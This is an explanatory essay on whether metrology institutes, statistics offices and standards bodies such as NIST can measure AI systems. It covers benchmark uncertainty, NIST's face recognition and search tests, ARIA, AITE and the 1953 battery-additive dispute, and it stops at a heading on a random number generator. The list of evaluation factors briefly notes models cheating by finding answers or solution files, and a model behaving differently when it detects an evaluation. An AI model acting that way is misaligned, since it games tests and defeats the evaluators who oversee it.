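# Statistics offices, metrology institutes and standards bodies as public capacity for AI evaluation

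## What these agencies do and what measuring an AI system requires

Most countries have organisations for careful measurement that long predate the computer. A metrology institute is the national laboratory that keeps a country's measurement references and develops measurement methods. A statistics office collects and publishes official figures under statistical law. A standards body, often a private organisation, runs the committees that agree on written technical standards. In the 2020s governments also began to want measurements of what AI systems can do, who uses them and how they fail. Britain set up a new institute to test the most capable models, while the United States put its testing centre inside its metrology institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

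### A thermometer, a price index and a hardness test

A metrology institute's typical product is a calibration. A thermocouple, for example, is a sensor that responds to temperature with a small voltage, and calibrating it means comparing its voltages with a set of known temperatures. Thermocouples degrade in great heat, and their readings drift by an amount the user cannot see. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024), by Adel, Bilson and colleagues at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the British metrology institute, describes how NPL engineers dealt with this drift. They put a small metal ingot inside the sensor. The metal melts at a known temperature, and the reading stays level while it melts. The difference between that reading and the true melting point is the drift, which the user can then correct for.

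The ingot serves as a reference material, which is a stable material with a property whose value is known well enough to check an instrument against. Its melting point is part of the international temperature scale, so the thermocouple's readings are traceable, meaning that an unbroken chain of comparisons links them to an agreed reference, with a stated uncertainty at each step. Measurement uncertainty is the range within which the true value is believed to lie, covering all known sources of error. Adel and colleagues write that "a measurement reported without an associated uncertainty is incomplete."

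For mass, the chain starts with the few laboratories that can realise the kilogram directly from its definition. They compare results in a three-year cycle and derive a consensus value. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, then calibrates mass standards for national institutes that lack the equipment to realise the kilogram themselves, according to its draft strategic plan (BIPM, 2025). National institutes calibrate the weights of commercial laboratories, and those laboratories check the scales in factories and shops. A customer who doesn't know a laboratory can look for accreditation, which is formal recognition by an authorised body that the laboratory is competent to carry out specified tests.

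To compile a consumer price index, statisticians choose a basket of goods and services, weight each item using surveys of household spending, and record prices every month. If households spend 70% of their money on rent and 30% on food, and rents rise 2% while food rises 10%, the index rises by 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10, or 4.4%. Calculating the index is easier than deciding whose spending counts, or what to do when this year's phone costs more than last year's and has a better camera. Nobody can settle such questions by comparing the index with the true cost of living, because no reference standard for it exists. Users trust the figure because the statistics office fixes its method in advance, publishes it and follows it even when the result is unwelcome.

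Standards bodies specify how to carry out a measurement. For example, an international standard defines the Brinell hardness test. In the most common version, a laboratory presses a hard-metal ball 10 millimetres across into a piece of metal with a force of about 29 kilonewtons, holds it there for about ten to fifteen seconds, and measures the width of the dent. The force divided by the dent's surface area gives the hardness number. A different ball or force can give a different number for the same steel, so the procedure is part of what "Brinell hardness" means. Laboratories check their machines on metal blocks of certified hardness.

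The three kinds of agency differ in who funds and controls them. Metrology institutes are mostly government bodies with government funding. NIST belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and the British state owns NPL. Above them is a conference of member states in which each state has one vote, as BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026) explains. Statistics offices are also publicly funded, but the law typically protects them by leaving methods and release dates to the statisticians. Many standards bodies are private. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is an association under Swiss law with national bodies as members, and the British Standards Institution is a company with a royal charter. They are funded largely by membership fees and sales, and company employees fill many of the committee seats. The US government favors this arrangement, and NIST's *The International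 AI Standards Landscape* (2026) promotes an approach to standards that is "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary." A minister who dislikes a result can therefore put pressure on a statistics office, while a standards committee is more exposed to pressure from the firms whose employees sit on it.

### What a score of 75% means

Most numbers about AI systems come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Evaluators also use red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its vulnerabilities. Uplift studies are experiments that measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, for instance with only an internet search. Governments worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

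Suppose a model solves 150 of 200 tasks, a score of 75%. The standard error is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 200, about 0.031, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% sampling interval of about ±6 points, from 69% to 81%.

The ±6-point interval holds only if the 200 tasks can stand for a random draw from a wider population of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes generalized accuracy, which is performance on that population, from benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these particular questions. The ±6 points describe generalized accuracy. A model's results vary partly because some tasks are harder for it than others, and partly because it may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If each source accounts for half of the variance, one run gives ±6 points for generalized accuracy and ±4.2 for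 benchmark accuracy. Ten runs of every task narrow the benchmark interval to ±1.3 but the generalized interval only to ±4.5, and narrowing the latter below about ±4.2 requires more tasks, however many runs are added.

This matters when people rank models, because two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. NIST noted this when it applied its statistical methods to 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks.

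All of that is sampling error, which statistics handles well. The interval leaves out most of the factors that can change the score. The fullest official list of these factors is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member government group.

- Prompting: a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. The group advises evaluators to tune prompts on one set of tasks and report results on a separate set.
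- Tools: a model with a web browser or a way to run code is a different system from the same model without one. It may also use the tools to cheat, by searching for the answers or finding solution files left in the test environment.
- Compute budget: more reasoning effort generally raises scores, at a higher cost, and so do repeated attempts when the scoring rule counts any success.
- Contaminated data: a model that met the tasks in training may score higher than it would on new ones. NIST's answer, in a programme that PYMNTS, in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, reported in July 2026, is a sequestered test set, which the evaluator keeps secret from developers.
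- Choice of tasks: evaluators drift towards tasks that a machine can grade, whether or not those are the tasks that matter.

If a better prompt lets the model solve 20 more tasks, the score becomes 85%, far outside the interval, even though neither figure is wrong. A metrologist would estimate the size of each such effect and combine them into one stated uncertainty. This is hardly ever done for AI systems. NIST's report on its pilot evaluation, ARIA, still listed "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" as under development.

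The 75% also can't be traced to a reference, because traceability requires one whose value laboratories agree on, and none exists for AI capabilities. There is no unit of reasoning, no model of certified ability and no set of tasks of certified difficulty. Human judgement of difficulty is a poor substitute. On one benchmark of expert-level science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty question writers assigned and the difficulty for the 22 models. Two laboratories that follow the same protocol may well agree on 75%, but their agreement shows that they ran the same test, not how close the result is to the ability they set out to measure.

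### The case for giving these agencies the job

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued for public measurement of AI more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Jess Whittlestone worked at a research centre in Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, an AI developer he had cofounded. They wrote that governments use inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but that governments relied on convening experts for AI, which was slow and haphazard. They warned that if nothing changed, companies' knowledge of AI would move further ahead of governments', surprises would lead to hurried laws, and private interests would fund measurement schemes that suited themselves.

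They wanted governments to continuously track the behaviour of systems already on the market, modelled on NIST's 2019 audit of more than a hundred face recognition systems. They also wanted governments to track research progress, which could be followed through benchmarks, publications and the amount of computation developers use. Outside contractors could do some of the work, but government should set the aims and hold the core data, partly so that officials would learn how to do this work.

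Whittlestone and Clark left open whether teams in existing agencies or a new department should measure AI systems, and they mention NPL, the UK's metrology institute, only in a footnote. In another footnote, they wrote that governments should test what an ordinary customer can buy, without privileged access to companies' internal technology. This approach works for a face recognition product but not for a model its developer has not released. More recent advocates are concerned with unreleased models. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities so that governments learn of dangerous models before release, though it concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

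In *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), published on 20 April, Anthropic urged Congress to fund NIST's work on AI measurement, which it called "shovel ready" compared with proposals for new regulators or a pause in development. The accompanying memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), asked for $15 million and 22 posts above the 2023 level, which would double the staff on NIST's AI programs. NIST could use the money to build a voluntary, centrally run testbed for language models, based on its face recognition tests, where developers would catch risks before release and compare their systems with the best available. These sums were small even for NIST, since the government requested $1.6 billion for the agency for 2024, including just under $40 million for AI, according to AI Business, in *Google-backed Anthropic Calls for More Public Funding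 for AI Standards*.

Anthropic argued that NIST had over a century of experience in building measurement infrastructure and was "thus the natural place" for AI. That conclusion depends heavily on the experience carrying over to AI, and most of it was with physical quantities. Face recognition is a better precedent, but it is a task with a right answer, because two photographs either show the same person or do not. Anthropic had a stake in the proposal, as a developer asking for a testbed that developers could decline to use. It also acknowledged that measurement was no panacea.

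The metrology institutes make a broader claim for themselves. In *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, NPL cites its independence from companies and its long experience of tracing measurement information from a primary standard to the point of use. It says this practice "can be applied to the AI system lifecycle," but does not show how it would apply to a general-purpose model. NPL's AI projects deal with heart traces, mammograms, wearable sensors and pollen, where the data all came from instruments.

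NPL acknowledges limits more openly than lobbying documents usually do. It concedes that thoroughness makes institutes slow and that they lack the money and staff of the large technology companies, with which it would be "unwise to compete." It doubts that most institutes have people who understand the social effects of AI, and it would leave the continuing certification of AI systems to others.

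### A capability is not a physical quantity

The main doubt about applying metrology to AI is that a system's capability may not be the sort of thing metrology measures. Unlike temperature, which exists whether or not anyone measures it, "mathematical reasoning" may not name any single property of a model. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman, who write for NIST's AI testing center, give the example of evaluators who claim to have measured reasoning when they have measured accuracy at answering maths problems. The problem is one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its name claims. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found widespread gaps in construct validity.

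The metrologists' own writing gives the doubt some support. Adel and colleagues want to treat a neural network as part of a measurement, and they say its inputs should then be traceable to a measuring device. This is easy for a network that reads a thermocouple, but the inputs to a chatbot that drafts a contract don't come from a measuring device.

Still, an agreed procedure can largely replace a physical reference, provided that everyone follows it and the number continues to predict something useful. Brinell hardness and the inflation rate are both conventions, and people use them to write steel contracts and set pensions. On this view, the statistics offices, which the 2021 and 2023 proposals hardly mention, may have as much to teach as the physics laboratories.

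The comparison with steel is limited because an AI model can learn the test. Developers train models on whatever text they can get, including published tests, and the International Network warns that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation. Any agreed AI test will therefore need frequent replacement, and each replacement breaks the series of comparable results. Price statisticians face a similar problem when they link a new basket of goods to an old one, but theirs is milder because shoppers don't change their habits to distort the index.

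An agency's usefulness here also depends on its independence, its skill and its conduct when challenged, which no definition of capability will settle. Its independence depends on who pays for the measurements and who gains from a particular result. According to slides by NIST (2026), one of its laboratories aims through its AI work to strengthen trust in AI, speed its adoption and "expand U.S. AI dominance". That last aim is awkward for anyone comparing American models with foreign ones. Staff also need to know how to get the best performance out of a language model, which they don't learn by knowing how to state an uncertainty. When someone contests a result, the agency may open its data, correct itself or give way.

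The last is reach, meaning access to the most capable models that is early and deep enough to matter. Metrologists themselves doubt they can get it. *Report from the CIPM Forum on Metrology and Digitalization (FORUM-MD)* (Rourke, 2026) summarises the view of a panel at their international workshop in March 2026 that big AI developers will not take the institutes seriously, and that the institutes would do better to work with governments on regulation.

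## NIST's shared tests of speech, search and face recognition

NIST has run public tests of speech recognition since 1987 (when it was still the National Bureau of Standards), text search since 1992 and face recognition since about 2000. All three use a method that researchers call a shared task.

1. The agency defines one task, such as transcribing telephone calls, and a metric for scoring it.
2. It holds back the test data, though it may give entrants similar data to practise on.
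3. Every system processes the same test data. Either the entrants run their own systems and send in the output by a deadline, or they hand over their software and the agency runs it.
4. The agency scores all entries in the same way and publishes the results.

### Speech and search

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the early speech tests. It had funded speech recognition in the early 1970s but stopped in 1976 amid disagreement over what the systems had achieved. When it resumed funding in the 1980s, it wanted a neutral body to score the systems. In the first task, systems transcribed queries about naval ships that people read aloud, using a vocabulary of only about 1,000 words.

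The metric was word error rate. A scoring program lines up the system's transcript with a correct one and counts the words the system replaced (S), dropped (D) and added (I). It divides the total by the number of words actually spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If someone says "show the ships in the gulf" and the system writes "show ships in the golf now", it has dropped one word, replaced one and added one. That is three errors for six spoken words, or 50%. The metric is crude, since a missing "the" counts as much as a wrong place name, but anyone can compute it and it has stayed the same for decades.

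On the ship queries, error rates fell from roughly 10% to under 5% in about five years, and NIST moved on to harder speech. The best system in its test of radio and television news got about 27% of words wrong in 1996 and 13.5% in 1998. Progress on telephone conversations was slower. On one set of recordings from NIST's 2000 test, the best error rate that year was a little under 20%, and Microsoft reported 5.1% on the same recordings in 2017. By then researchers had had the recordings for years, so the test was no longer sealed. It was also no longer much use for comparing machines with people, since Microsoft's professional transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% on it and IBM's had 5.1%.

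Scoring a search system requires people to judge which documents are relevant, because there is no correct transcript to compare its results with, as there is for speech. NIST and DARPA started TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, in 1992 with 25 research groups and about two gigabytes of news stories and official documents, far more text than academics had tested on before. Each group received 50 descriptions of what a user wanted to know and returned a ranked list of documents for each. The collection held hundreds of thousands of documents, too many to judge for every description, so NIST pooled the top-ranked documents from every list and had assessors judge only those. It counted all other documents as irrelevant.

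TREC, NIST's shared test of search systems, relied on human assessors to judge which documents were relevant. Ellen Voorhees, who managed TREC, had several assessors judge the same documents. Any two of them agreed on less than half of the documents that either thought relevant, yet replacing one assessor's judgements with another's barely changed the ranking of the systems. TREC scores were therefore a good basis for comparing systems, but a poor absolute measure of how well a system searched.

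NIST later commissioned RTI International, a research institute, to estimate the value of TREC. In 2010, RTI estimated that American search researchers had gained $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar that NIST and its partners had spent, and it attributed about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009 to TREC. The first estimate is more reliable because researchers can say roughly what building their own test collections would have cost them, while the second requires a guess at how search engines would have developed without TREC. Both estimates depend heavily on the answers of people who had benefited from the programme.

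### How a company enters the face recognition test

For the face recognition tests, a developer compiles its algorithm into a program that fits NIST's published interface and submits it. NIST runs the program on its own computers without seeing the source code, using photographs the developer never sees. Patrick Grother, who has long worked on the tests, said in a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, that they are free, open to developers from any country and repeated regularly, and that they are neither a certification nor a procurement exercise (Grother 2026). Entrants must let NIST publish the results. In 2020 NIST's policy was to list at most two algorithms per developer, which kept a company from filling the table with variants.

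A face recognition algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers and compares the lists from two photographs to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system classifies the photographs as showing the same person. The false match rate is the share of pairs of photographs of different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs of photographs of the same person that score below it.

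Suppose a tester wants a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The tester has the algorithm score a million pairs of photographs of different people and sets the threshold so that only ten pairs reach it. The tester then runs pairs that show the same person and counts how many fall below the threshold, which are false non-matches. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. An estimate based on only ten false matches has a sampling uncertainty of around ±60%, which is one reason these tests need millions of photographs.

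The threshold has to be set separately for each algorithm because developers choose their own scoring scales. In Grother's example, two recent algorithms both found a strong match between two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, but one scored the pair 6,803.72 and the other 0.4118. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns that such scores are not probabilities.

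The false match rate also depends on which strangers the tester pairs up, just as Brinell hardness depends on the test procedure. A study for the Department of Homeland Security found that pairing people of the same age, sex and race gave a rate about a hundred times higher than random pairing, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019).

### One face against a million

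Unlocking a phone takes one comparison. Police and border agencies often search a gallery, comparing one photograph with everyone in a database, and here a tiny error rate adds up. Take a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and a gallery of one million people. If the person is not in the gallery and the comparisons are independent, a search produces on average

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 false matches.

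With a false match rate of 0.00001, the chance of at least one false match in a search of a million records is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 99.995%. To limit false alarms to one search in a thousand, the operator would need a false match rate of about one in a billion.

Searches of smaller galleries produce fewer false alarms. In Grother's example, a casino checks its visitors against 500 known cheats at a false match rate of one in a million. Each search has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day would cause about five false alarms.

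Independence matters less for the average than for the probability. If some faces resemble many others, the average stays at ten, but the false matches are concentrated in fewer searches. Some search algorithms don't follow the formula. Their false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows, so NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says that their errors must be measured in actual searches.

Police investigators often set no similarity threshold and have the system return a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50. A search for someone who isn't in the database then returns only false candidates, and avoiding a misidentification depends on the person reviewing them. NIST's tests don't cover that review. Grother's talk includes the cases of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police wrongly arrested after face searches.

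### The 2019 study of demographic differences

By 2019 critics were widely accusing face recognition of racial bias. Much of the evidence came from two studies showing that software for guessing a person's sex did badly on Black women. Grother and colleagues pointed out that those studies had not tested face recognition, which is a different task, and set out to measure how its accuracy varied by race and sex.

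NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other collections, the team used country of birth as a stand-in for race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. They tested every algorithm as submitted, with no retraining, and used one threshold for everybody because most real systems do. Many academic researchers instead adjusted the threshold until each group had the same false positive rate, which hides differences in that rate between groups.

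False positives differed far more between groups than false negatives did.

| Error | Typical size of the difference | Groups with the highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, application photos | 10 to more than 100 times | West African, East African and East Asian people |
| False positives, mugshots | Varies by algorithm | American Indians, then African American and Asian people |
| False positives, by sex | 2 to 5 times | Women |
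| False negatives, mugshots | Usually below 3 times | Asian and American Indian people |
| False negatives, border photos | Usually below 3 times | People born in Africa and the Caribbean |

The pattern had exceptions. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter, although NIST did not investigate causes. Black people had the lowest false negative rates in the mugshots, possibly because of differences in the time between photographs. Price reported in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019) that African American women had higher false positive rates in gallery searches, which NIST tested on 1.6 million FBI mugshots. But a few of the most accurate search algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC, showed no detectable difference in false positives.

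The team compared averaging results across algorithms to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami, and refused to do it. It published more than 1,200 pages of charts, most showing one algorithm at a time, and told buyers to know their own algorithm.

Both sides of the argument found support in the study. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union said that even government scientists were now confirming that the technology was flawed and biased. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, stressed that the most accurate technologies had "undetectable" differences and that key government programmes used them. Stanley's reading fits most of the algorithms NIST tested, while the association's fits a handful, and "undetectable" applied only to their false positives in searches. The existence of better algorithms still matters a good deal, because a police force buys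 only one.

Some critics objected that results from well-lit official portraits are a poor guide to everyday use. Grother and colleagues replied that they had found large differences in false positives even in good photographs, where poor lighting could not be the cause. They acknowledged that they had not tested images from the internet or surveillance video.

The results also exposed a weakness in NIST's method. It had given developers demographic results since 2017, hoping they would fix the differences, but the team conceded that entrants mainly competed to reduce false negatives overall. It planned to publish figures to encourage developers to equalise false positive rates across demographic groups. NIST has since added demographic tables to its leaderboards, with summary measures that an international standard for biometric testing now requires.

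Accuracy has improved greatly since then, but many algorithms' error rates still differ widely between demographic groups. At the same threshold, a 2023 algorithm in Grother's 2026 talk falsely matches about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. In the gallery searches that NIST described in December 2025, one algorithm raised false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women, while another kept every group's false-alarm rate within a factor of three.

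Part of the factor of 200 comes from the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. Since false matches mostly occur within a group, this imbalance could account for a factor of about 3.4. The remaining factor of around 60 would come from the algorithm. An agency with a different gallery would see different numbers, so NIST presents the table as a way to compare algorithms, not to forecast how any particular system will perform.

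### From faces to chatbots

NIST has tried two ways of extending its testing to newer AI. The first, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), largely dropped the single score. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible, told GovCIO Media & Research that one number is often insufficient for such complex systems (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary restrictions, or give travel advice.

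In these everyday tasks, a spoiler stood in for private or dangerous information that a system should withhold, and a made-up landmark stood in for any falsehood stated with confidence. NIST tested each application with scripted prompts, red-teamers trying to break its rules, and ordinary users. Seven people then annotated 508 conversations.

Annotators were often unsure whether an application had broken its rules. In the set that NIST calls non-calibrated, they said yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell 111 times. In a smaller, calibrated set, they said yes 49 times and no 218 times. Among the clear answers, the share of violations was 29% in the non-calibrated set and 18% in the calibrated set.

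NIST combined the annotators' labels and the users' questionnaires into a risk score from 0 to 10. In its three worked examples, the overall score equals the worst score from the three kinds of test. One meal planner scored 6.30 overall because it did badly on a script of eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs, although it scored 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 with ordinary users. An average would have given about 4.2. Using the worst result is reasonable for a risk measure, but it means that a short script can determine the overall score. NIST also warns that the three applications' scores can't be compared with one another, although comparison is the main purpose of a shared task. The pilot also provides no evidence that an application that withholds the ending of *Friends* will withhold dangerous information.

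ARIA has since become more of a guide for other evaluators. In September 2026 NIST published a manual on planning evaluations of this kind.

The second programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), goes back to the older method. NIST launched it in late July 2026 for vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests:

- Quantum dots: reading images from tiny semiconductor devices that trap single electrons, with 641 trials scored by mean squared error.
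- Genomics: judging images of possible variants in human DNA, with 10,000 trials scored by average error rate.
- Public safety: recognising emergencies in images, with 3,000 trials scored by a cost function that weighs misses against false alarms.

Outside data providers contribute unpublished datasets, which NIST keeps private, and developers volunteer their models. NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that names each model and states the uncertainty of its scores, which would be an improvement on most AI benchmarks. With 10,000 trials, the sampling error on an error rate is at most about one percentage point.

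None of AITE's three tests measures whether a model is dangerous, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described the programme as focused on model safety. CAISI, the NIST centre that tests frontier models under separate agreements with developers, does that work. At launch, AITE had results from one model, an open-source model from autumn 2025 listed only as "Example Model 1". NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests in four phases but has given no dates.

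### Why the method worked, and what general-purpose models change

The older tests had narrow tasks whose results carried over to real use. A border agency, for example, wants to know how often software will confuse two travellers, and NIST can measure that on photographs taken at borders. A general-purpose model has no single use. AITE therefore tests narrow skills, but the results reveal little about the model as a whole. NIST's *FAQs* caution that results shouldn't be expected to hold for new data and tasks.

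NIST also kept its metrics the same for long enough to measure progress. Word error rate and false match rate mean the same today as they did twenty years ago, even though NIST has changed the recordings and photographs. Open-ended answers are harder to score, but TREC is an encouraging precedent because its rankings were stable even though its assessors disagreed. NIST would need to show the same for judgements of chatbots, and ARIA's pilot hasn't done so. Sealed data help here too, but the tests will still stop being useful when models can do nearly all the tasks, as happened with the telephone recordings.

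Vendors also took part, because a good result helps sell software. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised its first places in NIST's search test, which included a gallery of 12 million people, along with "Top Tier in Fairness" for false positives. The demographic tables have therefore given at least one company a reason to compete on equal treatment. Vendors that stay away can draw criticism. In 2020 a competitor, Rank One, told buyers to avoid prominent vendors that hadn't entered for three years or more, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. With these incentives, new companies were still entering in March 2026, even though NIST had published unflattering findings about the industry in 2019.

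Frontier developers have less to gain from NIST's tests than face recognition vendors do. They already have customers and plenty of other benchmarks to advertise, and a good score on quantum dots won't attract many subscribers. They also have more to lose by handing over a model, because it is worth far more than a face recognition program, and NIST would need much more computing power to run it. Amazon, which was selling face recognition to American police at the time, was not among the 99 developers in the 2019 study. It said its cloud service didn't suit NIST's way of testing. Most frontier models are cloud services too. NIST can test them over a connection to the developer's computers, as it did with the applications in ARIA, but then it has to send the developer its secret questions.

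## A battery additive and a random number generator: two disputes over NIST's independence

Developers who enter NIST's face recognition tests agree beforehand that NIST may publish their results. Without such an agreement, an unwelcome result can be much harder to defend. In 1953 the US Secretary of Commerce dismissed the director of the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, after the bureau found a battery additive worthless. NIST faced a different threat to its independence in 2006, when it published a standard containing a random number generator from the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, and it could very probably predict the generator's output.

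### Testing a packet of salts

If a lead-acid car battery is left discharged for a long time, hard crystals of lead sulfate grow on its plates and make it difficult to recharge. Salesmen had offered powders and liquids as remedies for battery trouble since about 1915. The bureau began testing them in 1919 and never found one that helped, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history. Many were mixtures of Epsom salt (magnesium sulfate) and Glauber's salt (sodium sulfate). In 1931 the bureau published a general warning that named no brands.

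Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer in Oakland, California, began selling a powder called AD-X2 in the late 1940s. The bureau's chemists found the same two salts in it. Ritchie insisted that his product was different, and a well-known retired chemist from Berkeley and many customer testimonials supported him. But customers who used AD-X2 also followed its directions, which included cleaning the battery posts, topping up the fluid and charging slowly. The historian Martin (2025) explains that the bureau's scientists thought these steps alone were likely to revive a weak battery. Testimonials couldn't separate the effect of the powder from that of the slow charge. That required a control group of similar batteries that got the same treatment without the powder.

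In 1952 Allen Astin, the bureau's director, tried to settle the matter with a test based on Ritchie's own procedure. He wrote to Ritchie beforehand that he would expect him to accept a negative result, and that the bureau would have to change its position if the result was positive. The bureau put AD-X2 into half the batteries, chosen at random. Only Astin knew which were which, so the scientists taking the measurements could not favour either group. The bureau allowed Ritchie to send an observer. Afterwards a panel that included Ritchie's people examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and couldn't tell them apart. The bureau reported in July that the additive had no beneficial effect.

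### The objections

Ritchie rejected the result because the bureau had changed his rule for adding water to the batteries. Battery acid gets denser as a battery charges, and under his procedure testers had to replace some acid with water whenever the density rose above 1.280 times that of water. AD-X2 itself makes the acid slightly denser, so this rule could have diluted the acid only in the treated batteries, making the comparison unfair. The bureau raised the limit to 1.325 and decided that if enough batteries in a charging line passed it, every battery in the line would get water. Astin thought Ritchie had agreed to this, but nobody had put it in writing. Ritchie called the change "ruinous" and complained of nine others.

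The bureau was right about the science, but the missing letter let Ritchie argue that it had tested the additive incorrectly. AI evaluators can expect the same objection from any developer who thinks the evaluators used the wrong prompt or settings.

Tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then seemed to contradict the bureau. In December 1952 the staff of the Senate's small business committee announced that MIT had found differences between treated and untreated batteries. Keith Laidler, a chemist whom Ritchie had hired, said in the same press release that AD-X2's value was now beyond reasonable doubt. MIT had not drawn that conclusion, and the staff had left out a comment by one of its scientists, who could not connect the effect with any benefit in normal use. The bureau repeated the work and confirmed one of eight findings. Treated batteries formed smaller gas bubbles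 while charging, but only in acid as weak as that in a nearly flat battery.

At hearings in June 1953, several senators asked how so many experienced customers could be wrong. Edward Thye, the committee's chairman, told Astin that people who kept buying the product "can't be all fools". Astin answered that a fleet owner would have useful evidence if he treated half his batteries, used both halves in the same way and checked them monthly. The senators wanted field tests, but Astin thought these would add cost and error but no knowledge. Martin points out that the senators' question wasn't absurd. The bureau could show that it had detected no benefit, but explaining why customers believed in one would have taken market research.

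A better objection concerned the bureau's power. The bureau had no authority to regulate anyone, but the Post Office relied on its tests when it issued a fraud order against Ritchie's company in February 1953. Sinclair Weeks, the new Secretary of Commerce, told the senators that a small business had no defence if the bureau made a mistake.

The bureau had also given its critics grounds for criticism. Its battery expert, George Vinal, tested AD-X2 privately in January 1949, but in June he was still writing to the National Better Business Bureau, a business-funded group, as though he hadn't. In 1950 the bureau broke its own rule against naming brands and let the same group publish the bureau's verdict on AD-X2 in a bulletin, which had a circulation of 50,000 copies. NIST's history concludes that the bureau followed its policy throughout the affair, which is hard to reconcile with the history's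 own account of that decision.

### Astin's dismissal and return

Weeks had been on the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. He got the Post Office to suspend the fraud order after three days. On 4 March his assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, stopped the bureau from giving the public any information about battery additives. The department's publications chief told the bureau to burn its circular on the subject but settled for having it locked away. The head of the bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data in case they disappeared. On 24 March Sheaffer asked Astin to resign. Weeks told the Senate committee a week later that the bureau had not been "sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place".

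The news reached the papers that morning, and the American Physical Society, then headed by Enrico Fermi, quickly protested along with other scientific societies. As many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave. Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery work, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused to arrange a review unless Astin stayed in the meantime. On 17 April, the day before the resignation was due to take effect, Weeks agreed to let Astin stay for the time being. Two weeks later Astin defended the bureau's values before some 500 physicists, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024). Weeks reinstated him permanently in August.

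Astin already had his job back when the Academy's committee reported at the end of October. The committee called the bureau's battery testing "excellent" and found the data adequate to support the view that AD-X2 was "without merit", as quoted in Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953).

Several of the bureau's protections were by design. Its experiments had controls and random assignment, so reviewers could check them. By law, it also had a Visiting Committee of outside scientists that reported to the Secretary every year, and the committee backed Astin.

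The bureau was also lucky. It was developing guided missiles and fuzes for the military, and its head of weapons work warned that losing staff would set back the country's missile programme. Astin was courteous and politically quiet, and even Thye said he would like to have Astin as a friend. Astin's predecessor, Edward Condon, was an outspoken liberal whom anti-communists had hounded from office in 1951, and Martin thinks the affair might have ended differently under another director. According to Martin, the Visiting Committee at first considered using the row to get a director it liked better.

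Even so, the finding lost its practical effect. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order in August 1953, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint against Ritchie in 1956. The ban on distributing the bureau's circular was apparently never lifted. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), a fuller account of the tests, stayed restricted until 2015. The bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products.

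In 1953, at the request of the Academy's committee, the bureau began a small field test. It put additive into three of six cells in its own power supply and returned all six to service. After ten and a half years, the treated cells had on average 3.5% of the capacity of the untreated ones. Six cells are too few to prove that the additive did harm, but the test gave no evidence that it helped.

### How someone could predict Dual_EC_DRBG

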